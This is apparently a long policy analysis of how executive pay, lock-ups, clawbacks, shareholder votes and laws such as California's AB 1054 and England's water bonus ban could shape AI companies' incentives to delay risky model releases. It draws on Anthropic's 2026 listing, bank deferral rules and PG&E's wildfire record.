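Anthropic's leaders are under a lock-up, which stops insiders from selling shares for some months after a company lists. Lock-ups are usually meant to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the founders' lock-up lasts up to a year from 18 November 2026. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that they can sell 29% of their shares after about 180 days. If the invented chief executive sold 29% of her shares before an accident, her break-even would rise from 6 points to 8.5.

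Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering itself, which was about 1.4% of Dario Amodei's stake. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders could sell sooner, with up to 315 million shares eligible for sale on the first day of trading. That is many times the roughly 24 million that existing holders sold in the offering. Nobody outside the company knows how many shares this group sold that day, because most of them don't have to report it.

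When Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, its founders were still months away from being able to sell shares, so a brief fall in the price would have cost them little. A similar decision will reveal more if the company makes it shortly before a large sale. The lock-up ends in stages, and outsiders know many of the dates in advance or can estimate them from the company's results. They can therefore check whether promises weaken shortly before insiders can sell.

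### Why the UK halved its deferral period for bankers

Bank regulators made deferral compulsory after the 2008 crisis. In the UK, the highest-paid senior managers had to wait up to seven years for their full bonus, and up to another year to sell the shares in it. The EU's 2019 banking directive is less strict, requiring at least four years, or five for senior managers at large banks.

In October 2025 the UK cut the longest period for which banks must defer bonuses from eight years to four. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says that the most senior bankers can now receive the first part of a bonus after one year instead of three. Banks used to have to defer 60% of the entire bonus if it exceeded £660,000. The 60% rate now applies only to the part above that threshold, which for a £1 million bonus is £340,000. The new rules also cover bonuses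 that banks had already awarded but not fully paid.

The regulators wanted to make Britain more competitive, and thought four years would still give banks enough time to spot problems. They also wanted to reverse a side effect of strict bonus rules. Banks had moved pay from bonuses into salaries, which they can't easily reduce when someone turns out to have been reckless. If an AI company deferred too much pay, its executives might also ask for larger salaries instead.

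The Bank of England does not estimate how much reckless lending the eight-year wait prevented, so its cut to four years is poor evidence on whether eight years worked better. The right period for AI is even harder to choose, because a thief who steals a model's weights could use them years later.

### Clawbacks

A clawback applies to money an executive has already received, so it can work even when a holding rule was too short. Suppose the invented chief executive sells half her shares for $250 million before the accident, and a clawback recovers all of it. The accident then costs her $375 million, and her break-even falls to 4 points. But if there is only a one-in-five chance that the board will enforce the clawback, she expects to lose $175 million, and her break-even is 8.6 points.

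Boards have reasons to leave a clawback unused. The executive may have spent the money or may sue to keep it, and the directors may have approved the decision that went wrong. Many boards avoid these problems by not adopting a clawback. *Not Clawing the Hand that Feeds You* (Huang, Lim and Ng, 2018) found that boards were less likely to adopt one if more of their directors had joined under the current chief executive. The link was stronger at companies more likely to need a clawback.

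A rule that the SEC adopted in October 2022 requires US companies on the main stock exchanges to have a written plan for recovering executives' pay if the company's financial reports prove inaccurate, according to the University at Buffalo (2025). A company with accurate accounts could release a dangerous model without triggering the rule.

FW Cook's *Clawback provisions that go beyond SEC requirements are prevalent among large-cap companies* puts the prevalence of clawbacks for reputational, financial or other harm to the company at 31%, and of those for breaking company policy at 25%. If an AI company wrote its safety commitments into company policy, a clawback for breaking policy could cover an executive who broke one of them, but it would not cover a board that rewrote the policy first.

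Executives might demand higher pay to offset the risk of losing it, which would weaken the case for clawbacks. Researchers tested this using 2019 to 2024 data on companies affected by the SEC rule. Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) reports that chief executives' pay did not rise and that companies kept performance-based pay at similar levels. Instead, the companies hired more accountants and spent more on audits. If executives responded similarly to a safety clawback, they would spend more on testing.

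In an earlier master's thesis, by contrast, Aanen (2018) matched companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily with similar companies and found that total pay rose after adoption, mainly in the part that does not depend on performance. The results may differ because an executive can escape a voluntary clawback by moving to a company without one, which gives her more bargaining power. Companies that choose to adopt clawbacks may also be changing their pay for other reasons. A single AI lab that introduced a safety clawback would be adopting it voluntarily, so it should expect to pay its executives more in return.

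The wording of a clawback matters as much as its size. After companies adopt clawbacks for accounting errors, they have to correct their accounts less often, but some executives appear to raise reported profits by moving money from research to equipment. Research spending reduces profit immediately, while the cost of equipment is spread over several years, and accounting clawbacks don't cover that choice. Executives could likewise avoid a clawback for "a serious safety incident" by disputing what counts as one.

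### Pay in the company's debt

A company can also pay an executive partly in its own debt, such as a promise of $10 million in ten years. She gains nothing from this debt if the share price doubles, and she loses only if the company cannot pay. This is meant to make her care about the company's survival as its lenders do.

Suppose the invented chief executive swaps half her shares for $250 million of the company's debt. The delay now costs her only $7.5 million. If an accident bankrupted the company, she would lose her remaining shares and, assuming lenders recovered 40% of what they were owed, another $150 million.

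| What she holds | Break-even if the accident halves the share price | Break-even if the accident bankrupts the company |
|---|---|---|
| $500m in shares | 6 points | 3 points |
| $250m in shares, $250m in debt | 6 points | 1.9 points |

Debt owed to an executive makes her more careful only about accidents that could bankrupt the company. A very rich company could survive an accident that did enormous harm to other people, and its debt would hardly lose value. The effect also disappears if the company sets money aside to guarantee the payment or lets her withdraw it early.

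Banks have tried similar schemes. Credit Suisse paid part of some bonuses in awards that staff would lose if the bank ran too short of capital, and it still collapsed in 2023. This is a weak test of such schemes because the awards were a small part of most people's pay. Lenders also do not always favour safety. Injuries increased after lenders gained power over indebted companies, and an executive with a lender's interests might likewise cut spending on safety.

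### Harm that never reaches the share price

Holding rules give an executive the interests of a long-term shareholder. In the invented company, that puts her break-even at 6 points, compared with 0.6 for the public. A harsh clawback or paying her partly in debt can lower her break-even a little further. None of these tools penalizes her for harm to outsiders that does not also hurt the company. If a terrorist used a model to design a weapon and nobody could prove which model had helped, the share price might barely move, and she could hold her shares for 20 years without losing anything.

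Deferring pay also does little to deter a catastrophe. If an accident destroys only the company, an executive who has sold half her shares is $250 million better off than one who has kept them all. If it also destroys the banks and the courts, the cash is worthless and nobody can claw it back. A holding rule would then give her no reason to avoid the accident beyond the harm she would suffer herself.

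### Paying the people who assess risk in cash

AI companies pay many of their safety staff, including people who help decide whether a model is fit for release, partly in shares. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees have combined holdings of $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, although early recruits probably have far more than recent ones. An employee with the average holding would lose $1.3 million if a safety delay lowered the share price by 3%.

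A company could remove much of this conflict by paying its risk assessors only in cash. US rules similarly forbid accountants to own shares in a company they audit. Assessors who already hold shares would also have to sell them, or the change would make little difference for years.

A large lab should be able to afford to pay the people who assess risk in cash instead of shares. If 100 of them each received $600,000 a year in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $60 million a year, which is about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A start-up with little cash would find it harder.

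Recruitment is a bigger problem. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $1.5 trillion when it listed 20 months later. A tester who had chosen cash would have missed that gain while colleagues in other teams grew rich. Few people would give up such a chance without a much higher salary, and researchers might avoid risk assessment or leave it for better-paid work on making models more capable. The company would also have to define who counts as an assessor, which is difficult when researchers move between testing and building models.

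Some people argue that testers should own shares because a warning would then cost them money. A tester who stands to lose $1 million by recommending a delay is easier to believe than one who loses nothing. Colleagues may also trust a tester more if her pay rises and falls with theirs. These advantages matter most at a company that ignores its own test results. If a company has decided in advance how it will respond to each result, the tester doesn't need to prove her sincerity by losing money. The argument also applies only to warnings that testers give, and a tester with $44 million of shares may persuade herself not to give one.

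Cash pay could make assessors too cautious, because they would get the blame for an accident but no reward for a successful release. They would also still depend on their employer for their salary and career. An executive who owns $20 billion of shares could still overrule them, so their findings should also go to independent directors.

Another suggestion is to pay assessors a large prize if events prove them right. But when a company acts on a warning, it may prevent the accident that would have proved the assessor right, so most of the prizes would go to people whose warnings had failed to persuade anyone.

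### Founders who promise to give their shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. At the offer price of $83, the pledged shares would be worth about $112 billion. If the founders keep the pledges, they might seem to have little reason to care about the share price.

The pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes notes, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. The size of each pledge is clear, but like a voluntary safety commitment, it has no deadline and nobody can enforce it. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each founder still holds about $20 billion of shares. They would also remain very rich after giving, since the 20% they would each keep is worth about $4 billion.

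A founder who intends to give the money away may still want a higher share price. Each extra dollar on the share price adds about $190 million to what each founder can give. Someone with $20 billion would hardly notice another billion in personal spending, but a charity could buy many vaccines with it. The pledge could therefore make a founder care more about an extra billion, and make a risky release easier to justify.

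However, someone who gives to help strangers ought to count harm to strangers too. If the invented chief executive gave equal weight to everyone's gains and losses, her break-even would be 0.6 points, the same as the public's, whatever she planned to do with her shares. A pledge is therefore more useful as evidence of a founder's character than as a change in incentives. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), Dario Amodei set out his pledge in a January 2026 essay, in which he called on people who grow rich from AI to deal with its economic consequences. Even a sincere donor can underestimate the danger of a model whose success would pay for the gifts.

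Giving sooner would make the pledges more credible. Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name, about 2% of the total, were already in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity while the donor recommends how to spend it. Amodei no longer owns those shares but still votes them. He has given up his financial interest in them, but a higher share price would still give the funds more to donate, unless they sold the shares and invested in something else.

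Sataua explains that founders can also give away up to 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and keep their say over the special share that controls general votes. A founder who kept only the remaining 2% would have about $400 million left in the company, and would be closer to Sam Altman's position at OpenAI, with great influence and relatively little money at stake.

Anthropic's charitable fund depends on growth more directly than the founders' pledges do. It began with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. The first addition would become possible at about $124.50 a share and be worth more than $40 billion. Anyone at Anthropic who cares about the fund's work therefore has a reason to want the shares to reach that price, much like an executive whose award pays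 out at a market-value target. The board could weaken this incentive by adding shares on fixed dates instead, or by adding them only if the company has kept its safety commitments.

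## Using shareholder votes and engagement

Few boards will tie executives' pay to safety, or make executives hold their shares for longer, unless someone asks them to. An investor can ask in private, put a proposal to the other shareholders, vote against the executives' pay, vote against directors, or sell its shares. Each step is more hostile than the one before, but not always more effective.

### Asking in private

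Most investors start with a letter or a meeting. A large fund can usually meet a director, while someone with 50 shares may get a form letter. Private talks let a company change course without admitting it was wrong. But the company may reply politely without committing to anything, and outsiders cannot tell whether the talks achieved anything.

Precise questions make a vague answer easier to spot. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest asking an AI company who inside it can stop a release, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They accept an answer only if it gives a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure, and either cites a stop that the company has used or tested or admits that it has done neither. An answer such as "Jane Smith has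 been able to halt any training run since March, and has halted two out of 30" would pass, but "Our board takes safety very seriously" contains none of these details.

The investor should also ask the company to publish its answer. US rules generally forbid a company from giving a favoured investor information that would move the share price, and other people can check a public answer a year later.

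### Shareholder proposals about AI

A shareholder proposal is a short request that a company prints in its proxy statement for all shareholders to vote on. Under the current US rule, someone who has owned $25,000 of shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can file one. Most proposals are advisory, so a board may legally ignore one even if a majority votes for it.

Shareholder proposals about AI have become more common, but they now receive less support. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, puts their average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals covered discrimination by generative AI, deepfakes, the effects of AI-targeted advertising on human rights and, more recently, data centres' use of energy and water.

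The table adds results from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), *Meta AGM Results* and Microsoft (2025). Microsoft holds its meeting in December, so its latest results are from 2025.

| What shareholders asked for | Company and year | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI | Microsoft 2024 | about 36% |
| | Microsoft 2025 | 13% |
| | Alphabet 2025 and 2026 | 12% both times |
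| | Meta 2025 and 2026 | 10% both times |
| Report on how the company will keep its climate promises despite AI's energy use | Amazon 2025 and 2026 | 20%, then 18% |
| | Alphabet 2026 | 7% |
| | Meta 2026 | 7% |
| Report on how well the company checks whether customers use its technology to abuse human rights | Microsoft 2025 | 26% |
| Report on misinformation made with AI | Alphabet 2026 | 9% |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | Microsoft 2025 | 9% |
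| Report on data protection and AI chatbots | Meta 2026 | 7% |
| Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | Alphabet 2026 | 4% |
| Report on censorship in generative AI | Microsoft 2025 | 0.7% |
| An AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon 2026 | almost none |

None of these proposals was about whether a company was keeping its promises to test dangerous models or hold them back. The climate proposals are the closest in form, because shareholders used them to ask how a company will keep a voluntary promise that AI has made more expensive. All three companies told shareholders to vote against the climate proposals, arguing that their existing disclosures were enough, according to Insurance Journal (2026). An investor could borrow the wording and ask Alphabet to explain how it will keep its Seoul commitments if a rival releases a more capable model first.

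Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that, across the whole market, governance proposals won far more support in 2026 than environmental and social ones. Presenting a safety proposal as a matter of governance may not be enough to win that support, since the request for audit committee oversight at Alphabet did this and won only 4%.

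It is hard to trace any change at these companies to a vote on AI. Alphabet created a board committee for risk and compliance in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the audit committee proposal. The proposal probably had little to do with the committee's creation, because Alphabet had agreed earlier in 2025 to create such a committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust record. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* nonetheless treats this as the one case in which a proposal may have influenced the company.

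Microsoft is a better case. In June 2026, six months after 26% of votes supported the human rights proposal, it announced stricter human rights checks on its work with national security agencies, according to *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026). Microsoft made the announcement after an internal review, which it had started because journalists reported that Israel's military was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Employees had protested too, so the vote was at most one of several pressures.

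The investors behind the proposal consider Microsoft's response inadequate because the company's published summary sets no deadlines for the promised improvements and does not state whether the military used the data to choose targets in Gaza (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, 2026). Shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December. Its backers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before.

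### Reading a vote at a dual-class company

The published results of shareholder votes at Alphabet and Meta don't show how most investors voted. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class C shares have none, and its Class B shares, nearly all of which belong to insiders, have ten. Alphabet does not publish results by class, but an outsider can estimate them by assuming that every Class B share voted as the board advised.

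| Alphabet's 2026 vote on AI training data | Votes for | Votes cast, including abstentions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official result | 1.51bn | 12.37bn | 12% |
| Class B, by assumption | 0 | 8.36bn | 0% |
| Everyone else | 1.51bn | 4.01bn | 38% |

The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 7.47 billion votes between them. Excluding only their votes leaves 4.90 billion, and the 1.51 billion votes for the proposal are 31% of that. The proposal therefore received between roughly a third and two-fifths of the other votes, although its official share was an eighth.

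The proposal could not have passed without votes from some insiders. If every other voter had supported it, it would have won 32% (4.01 ÷ 12.37). A proposal to give all Alphabet shares equal votes nearly reached that maximum, winning 31%, which means about 96% of the votes outside Class B supported it.

Low official totals can also keep a proposal off the next ballot. A company may leave out a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it won less than 15% the last time. Alphabet could therefore leave the training data proposal off its 2027 ballot. Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, so their published percentages don't need that adjustment, and a proposal can win there.

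### Votes on pay and votes against directors

Shareholders rarely reject executives' pay. Between January and May 2026, pay plans at 1,108 US companies won 92.3% of votes on average, and only six failed, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Because support is usually so high, even a narrow win can embarrass a board.

Alphabet's pay plan won 81% of the vote in June 2026, but most votes from shares outside Class B probably went against it, with an estimated 41% in favor. Alphabet's shareholders won't vote on pay again until 2029. Meta also holds its pay vote every three years. A 2026 proposal to make the vote annual won 27%, which Glass Lewis says was a majority of the votes outside the founder's control.

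When investors vote against executive pay, the board may conclude that they think the chief executive earns too much, even if some of them wanted a safety condition on her shares. An investor who wants such a condition should say so in a public letter before the vote. Shareholders can also file a proposal asking for one, but a proposal at Meta that linked executive pay to child safety won just 3.4% of the vote.

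Boards respond to weak pay votes by holding more meetings with investors, and nearly all win more than 80% support the next year, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*. Support may rise because the pay plans improve or because boards sell them better.

Shareholders can also vote against individual directors. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign. John Hennessy, who chairs the committee responsible for governance, won 85% of the vote in 2026, the lowest of any director, and an estimated 54% excluding Class B shares. An investor who thinks a company broke a safety promise can vote against the chair of the committee that was supposed to oversee that promise.

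Shareholders can also nominate rival candidates for the board. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three of the oil company's 12 board seats with the support of the largest index fund managers. New directors can do more than any advisory vote because they help decide what the company does. But Engine No. 1 argued largely that Exxon had earned poor returns on its oil investments, so the same funds might not vote to replace the directors of a reckless AI company if it was very profitable.

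### US regulators are withdrawing from the process

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal from its proxy statement asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and the rest in August 2026. A company must still file its reasons for leaving out a proposal at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A shareholder who disagrees has to go to court, as six did in the 2026 proxy season.

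SEC chairman Paul Atkins takes the small number of lawsuits, six, as a sign that the staff's involvement was unnecessary. He also says that companies left out proposals about as often as before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. At Amazon, however, four of the 12 proposals the company tried to leave out in 2025 reached the ballot anyway, while none of the seven it tried to leave out in 2026 did. There may also have been few lawsuits because few orders of nuns and small pension funds can afford to sue Amazon.

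On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that requires companies to print shareholder proposals. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back state law. Without the rule, proposals would depend on state law and each company's bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote. If a shareholder raised a proposal that the company had not printed, management could in many cases cast other shareholders' votes on it, unless those shareholders had ticked a box to prevent this.

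The SEC expects the rule to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta, has a stake in the rule because he files proposals himself. He warns that the SEC could hold its final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season.

Companies can choose to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals. Microsoft agreed in September to do so through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Investors could ask Alphabet, Amazon and Meta for the same commitment now, while they can still file a proposal demanding it.

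### Funds that own the whole market

Many of the biggest shareholders are index funds, which own shares in nearly every listed company. If one company causes a disaster, these funds lose money on the others too. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that these investors therefore have a financial reason to make a company reduce the harm it does, even at some cost to that company. Her main example was climate change.

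Suppose a fund owns 5% of the invented company from earlier. A delay would cost that company's shareholders $3 billion, and an accident would cost them $50 billion. The accident would also do $450 billion of harm to outsiders, including $150 billion to other listed companies, of which the fund also owns 5%.

| | Cost of the delay | Cost of the accident | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
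| Investor with 5% of this company only | $150m | $2.5bn | 6 points |
| Fund with 5% of every listed company | $150m | $10bn | 1.5 points |
| The public | $3bn | $500bn | 0.6 points |

The outside tests would cut the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The fund gains from waiting for them, but the investor who owns only this company loses.

Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School reached a similar position from investment theory in *Systematic Stewardship* (2021). A fund that holds thousands of companies loses little when one goes bankrupt for reasons of its own, but it cannot diversify away a risk that hits them all at once, such as a financial crisis or climate change. Gordon therefore wants index funds to focus on these shared risks and spend less effort on improving individual companies. A severe AI accident would fit his description. He presents this approach as a way to get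 investors a better return for the risk they take, so it does not require fund managers to put ethics ahead of clients' money.

Shareholders may generally vote with the rest of their portfolio in mind. Laster's ruling in the Meta case does not prevent this, because it concerned the duties of directors.

Fund managers may have too little to gain to push for this. In the example, the fund's investors gain $200 million from the lower risk and lose $150 million from the delay, a net gain of $50 million. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $25,000, which is not enough to pay for one AI safety specialist. Rival funds that track the same index get the same benefit without doing any work. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst made this argument about index funds in 2019, and added that managers have reasons to avoid annoying the companies they invest in. However, Azar, Duro and colleagues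 (2021) found that companies' carbon emissions tended to fall after the three largest index fund managers bought more of their shares, though this does not prove that the managers caused the fall.

The fund also owns shares in the company's rivals, so their gains can offset part of its loss from a delay. If $2 billion of the $3 billion that a delay costs shareholders goes to rivals in the portfolio, the fund loses only $50 million and breaks even at 0.5 points. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay may not make anyone safer. To prevent this, the fund would have to press every lab at once, and a general slowdown could hurt its many holdings in AI companies and their suppliers.

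Pressing all the leading labs is also legally risky. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. Fund managers might fear a similar lawsuit if they told all the leading labs to slow down.

Even a diligent fund would count only part of the harm. In the example, $300 billion falls on people and organisations outside the stock market and does not appear in the fund's returns. The fund's calculation would leave out harm to a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares, as well as deaths that do not change company profits.

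### When voting does more than selling

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared shareholder voting with selling shares and with consumer boycotts. In their model, if most investors care a little about harm to others, voting produces the best result for society and selling does not.

A small shareholder in the invented company shows why. She owns $10,000 of its $100 billion in shares. After counting the lower risk of an accident, the delay costs shareholders $2 billion on balance, of which her part is $200. It benefits everyone else by about $7 billion. If her vote decides the matter, she should choose the delay as long as her λ, the weight she gives to other people's gains and losses, is above

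200 ÷ 7,000,000,000 = 0.00000003.

Almost any shareholder would pass this test. It is far easier to meet than the 5/6 threshold in Hart and Zingales's earlier example because the shareholder bears only a tiny part of the cost.

If she sells instead, somebody else buys her shares. When many people sell for the same reason, the price falls, but buyers who don't care about the harm then buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall. A board that cares only about market value would agree to the delay if the sales lowered the share price by more than the 2% that the delay would. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that selling on ethical grounds has had too little effect on companies' cost of capital to change their investment decisions. People who sell also give up their votes, often to someone less scrupulous.

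Broccardo and colleagues find that if most investors are purely selfish, selling shares does more than voting, because the conscientious investors will lose every vote. In that case, neither approach generally produces the best result. The researchers also assume that shareholders can vote on the decision and know roughly how much harm is at stake. In practice, shareholders seldom vote on whether to release an AI model, fund managers cast many of their votes for them, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm. At a company whose founders hold most of the votes, the other shareholders cannot change the outcome, however much they care about the harm.

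### What shareholders could do at Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of general votes through their special share, so a majority of them can defeat any ordinary proposal. Outsiders will have to adjust Anthropic's results, much as they do Alphabet's, to see how the Class A votes were cast. If everyone votes and the founders' share opposes a proposal, 20% support overall means about 40% of the Class A votes supported it.

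Shareholders can also write to Anthropic's trustees, who choose most of the board. A public letter from several large funds, asking the trustees to find out why Anthropic weakened a particular promise, would probably achieve more than a vote that the founders can win by themselves.

Large investors have more influence when Anthropic is raising new money. It still needs several hundred billion dollars for computing, and investors deprive it of cash if they refuse to buy new shares or bonds, but not if they sell existing shares to someone else. A fund considering a $5 billion purchase could ask Anthropic to publish the trust agreement first, or to promise that embedded evaluators may report a missed test without the company's consent. This works only if other investors won't supply the money without conditions, and demand for the November offering suggests that many would supply it. OpenAI's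 investors can make similar demands in each private funding round.

Shareholders have even less power at SpaceX. Elon Musk held well over half of the votes before it listed, and it has no trust or foundation to write to. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, also allows companies based there to accept proposals only from shareholders who own $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of them. If the SEC abolishes the federal rule, small investors could lose the chance to put proposals to a vote at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Selling shares would send a weak signal, because SpaceX's share price depends on rockets and satellites as well as on AI. Lenders and large customers can refuse to sign a contract, so they are better placed than most SpaceX shareholders to hold xAI to its promises.

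## Changing the incentives by law: bonus bans, dividend limits and liability

Investors can ask a board to change executives' pay or hold back a dividend, but only a court, a regulator or a legislature can force it to. Governments have forced electricity and water companies to do both, so those industries offer the best evidence of what such rules achieve.

### Why a judge stopped PG&E's dividends

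Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs power lines across northern and central California, many of them through dry forest. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety laws and obstructing the investigation. William Alsup, a federal judge, supervised its five years of probation, which began in January 2017.

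PG&E's equipment later started fires that killed far more people. The worst, the Camp Fire of November 2018, killed 85 and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

Alsup thought PG&E had put its shareholders first. It had paid them $1.9 billion in dividends in 2016 and 2017, according to Reorg (2019), or $1.7 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Tells PG&E to Hold Dividends* (2019). Over the same period, he wrote, it "knowingly failed to trim or remove thousands of trees" that it had identified as hazards. In April 2019 he barred PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with every tree-clearing rule that applied to it. He also ordered it to meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, which made those targets legally binding. One target was to remove 375,000 hazardous trees that year, up from 160,000 the year before.

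The dividend ban cost shareholders little because PG&E had already suspended its dividend in December 2017, as the company pointed out when it first resisted the plan (KPBS, 2019). PG&E also told the court that constant, perfect compliance was unrealistic, because a tree that passes inspection can become a hazard the next day (PG&E, 2019). Read literally, the condition might never have let dividends resume. A similar rule for an AI company would need an end point the company can reach, such as four weeks of outside testing.

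The ban also did not address the cause of the deadliest fire. Investigators traced the Camp Fire to a worn metal hook on a transmission line about a century old, a fault that clearing trees would not have fixed. PG&E also did some of the tree work in the wrong places. California's utility regulator found that less than 5% of the company's enhanced tree clearance in 2020 was on its 20 riskiest lines.

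### What California offered in return for safer pay

In July 2019 California's legislature passed AB 1054, which set up a fund of about $21 billion to help the state's three big private electricity companies pay for fire damage. If a company holds a state safety certificate, regulators presume that it acted reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt, and the law caps what its shareholders must repay to the fund.

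To get the certificate, a company needs state approval for how it pays its executives. Bonuses must depend on measurable and enforceable safety results. New contracts must limit guaranteed cash, and executives must wait at least three years for a significant part of their pay. A company may cancel all incentive pay after it causes a fatal fire, but the law does not require this.

A government could offer AI developers a similar deal, such as a cap on some damages for companies whose pay plans and testing it has approved. If it approves them too easily, the cap could make companies less careful.

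PG&E's fires continued. In September 2020 a pine fell on one of its lines and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. In July 2021 another tree started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. The state renewed the company's safety certificate about six months later. Patti Poppe, who became chief executive in January 2021, received $51.2 million for that year, much of it in shares replacing awards she gave up when she left her previous employer. When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" and counted at least 31 fires and 113 deaths over the five years.

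PG&E's record has improved since then, and the company reported no major fires from its equipment in 2023 or 2024. The pay rules may have helped, but PG&E had also set its lines to cut the power within a tenth of a second when something touches them. By its own figures, this reduced fires on those lines by 68% in 2022. The company also shut off power in high winds, and early 2023 was unusually wet. It found the new settings so effective that it ended its enhanced tree-clearing programme. A law tying executives' pay to the number of trees removed would have given them a reason to continue that programme.

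PG&E resumed paying dividends in late 2023, at one cent a share. Southern California Edison is also subject to AB 1054. Its equipment started more fires in 2024 than in 2023, but its executives' bonuses still rose, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### The ban on bonuses at English water companies

The UK's Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, ban bonuses at companies that fail certain tests. *Ofwat imposes performance-related pay prohibitions* (Mitchell, 2025) lists the triggers: breaching a main statutory duty or the company's licence, receiving the lowest environmental rating, having a pollution incident in the most serious category, and being convicted of a crime. The ban covers only chief executives and finance chiefs.

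In its first year the rule banned bonuses at six companies: Thames, Yorkshire, Anglian, Wessex, United Utilities and Southern. It blocked more than £4 million of bonuses, according to Ofwat's *New bonus rule blocks £4m in first year of operation* (2025). The previous year, bonuses for water bosses in England totalled £7.6 million, according to the UK government's *Government's new law sees unfair bonuses banned for six water companies*.

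Companies may still pay executives some of the money in other ways. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Nicola Shaw, the head of Yorkshire Water, had received £1.3 million over two years from its parent company, and that Yorkshire Water's accounts had not disclosed the payments. They show how a company could avoid a bonus ban, although they began before this one. In November 2025 Ofwat proposed a rule to stop related companies from paying the bonuses instead (The Canary, *Ofwat blocks boss bonuses*, 2025). Thames Water had also given 21 managers about £2.5 million in retention payments in April 2025, which rewarded them for staying rather than for performance.

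It is too early to know whether salaries will rise to replace the lost bonuses. The ban allows this, and banks moved pay into salaries when regulators restricted bonuses. The ban's effect on pollution is also unclear. Wessex Water could not pay executive bonuses for the year to March 2025 because of a conviction for a spill that killed more than 2,000 fish, but the spill happened in 2018. With a seven-year gap, the executives in charge during a spill may leave before they lose a bonus.

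A similar ban would do little to change the decisions of an AI company's founders. The invented company's chief executive breaks even on a delay for outside tests if the tests cut the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points. A law that cancelled her $5 million bonus after an accident would lower that threshold only to 5.9 points, while one that cancelled it for skipping the tests would lower it to 4. The law would also have to define a bonus broadly, because a ban on performance pay might miss Anthropic's restricted stock units, which vest if the holder stays at the company.

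English water companies also face limits on dividends. If a company's credit rating falls too far, it enters "cash lock-up" under its licence and cannot pay a dividend without Ofwat's consent. Thames, Southern and South East were all in lock-up in November 2025. Ofwat had fined Thames £18.2 million that May for paying dividends that did not reflect its performance. The lock-up improves on Alsup's order because it starts automatically, without anyone having to prove a crime. But the trigger is a company's credit rating, which could be excellent at a rich AI company with poor safety.

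### A company cannot pay more than it has

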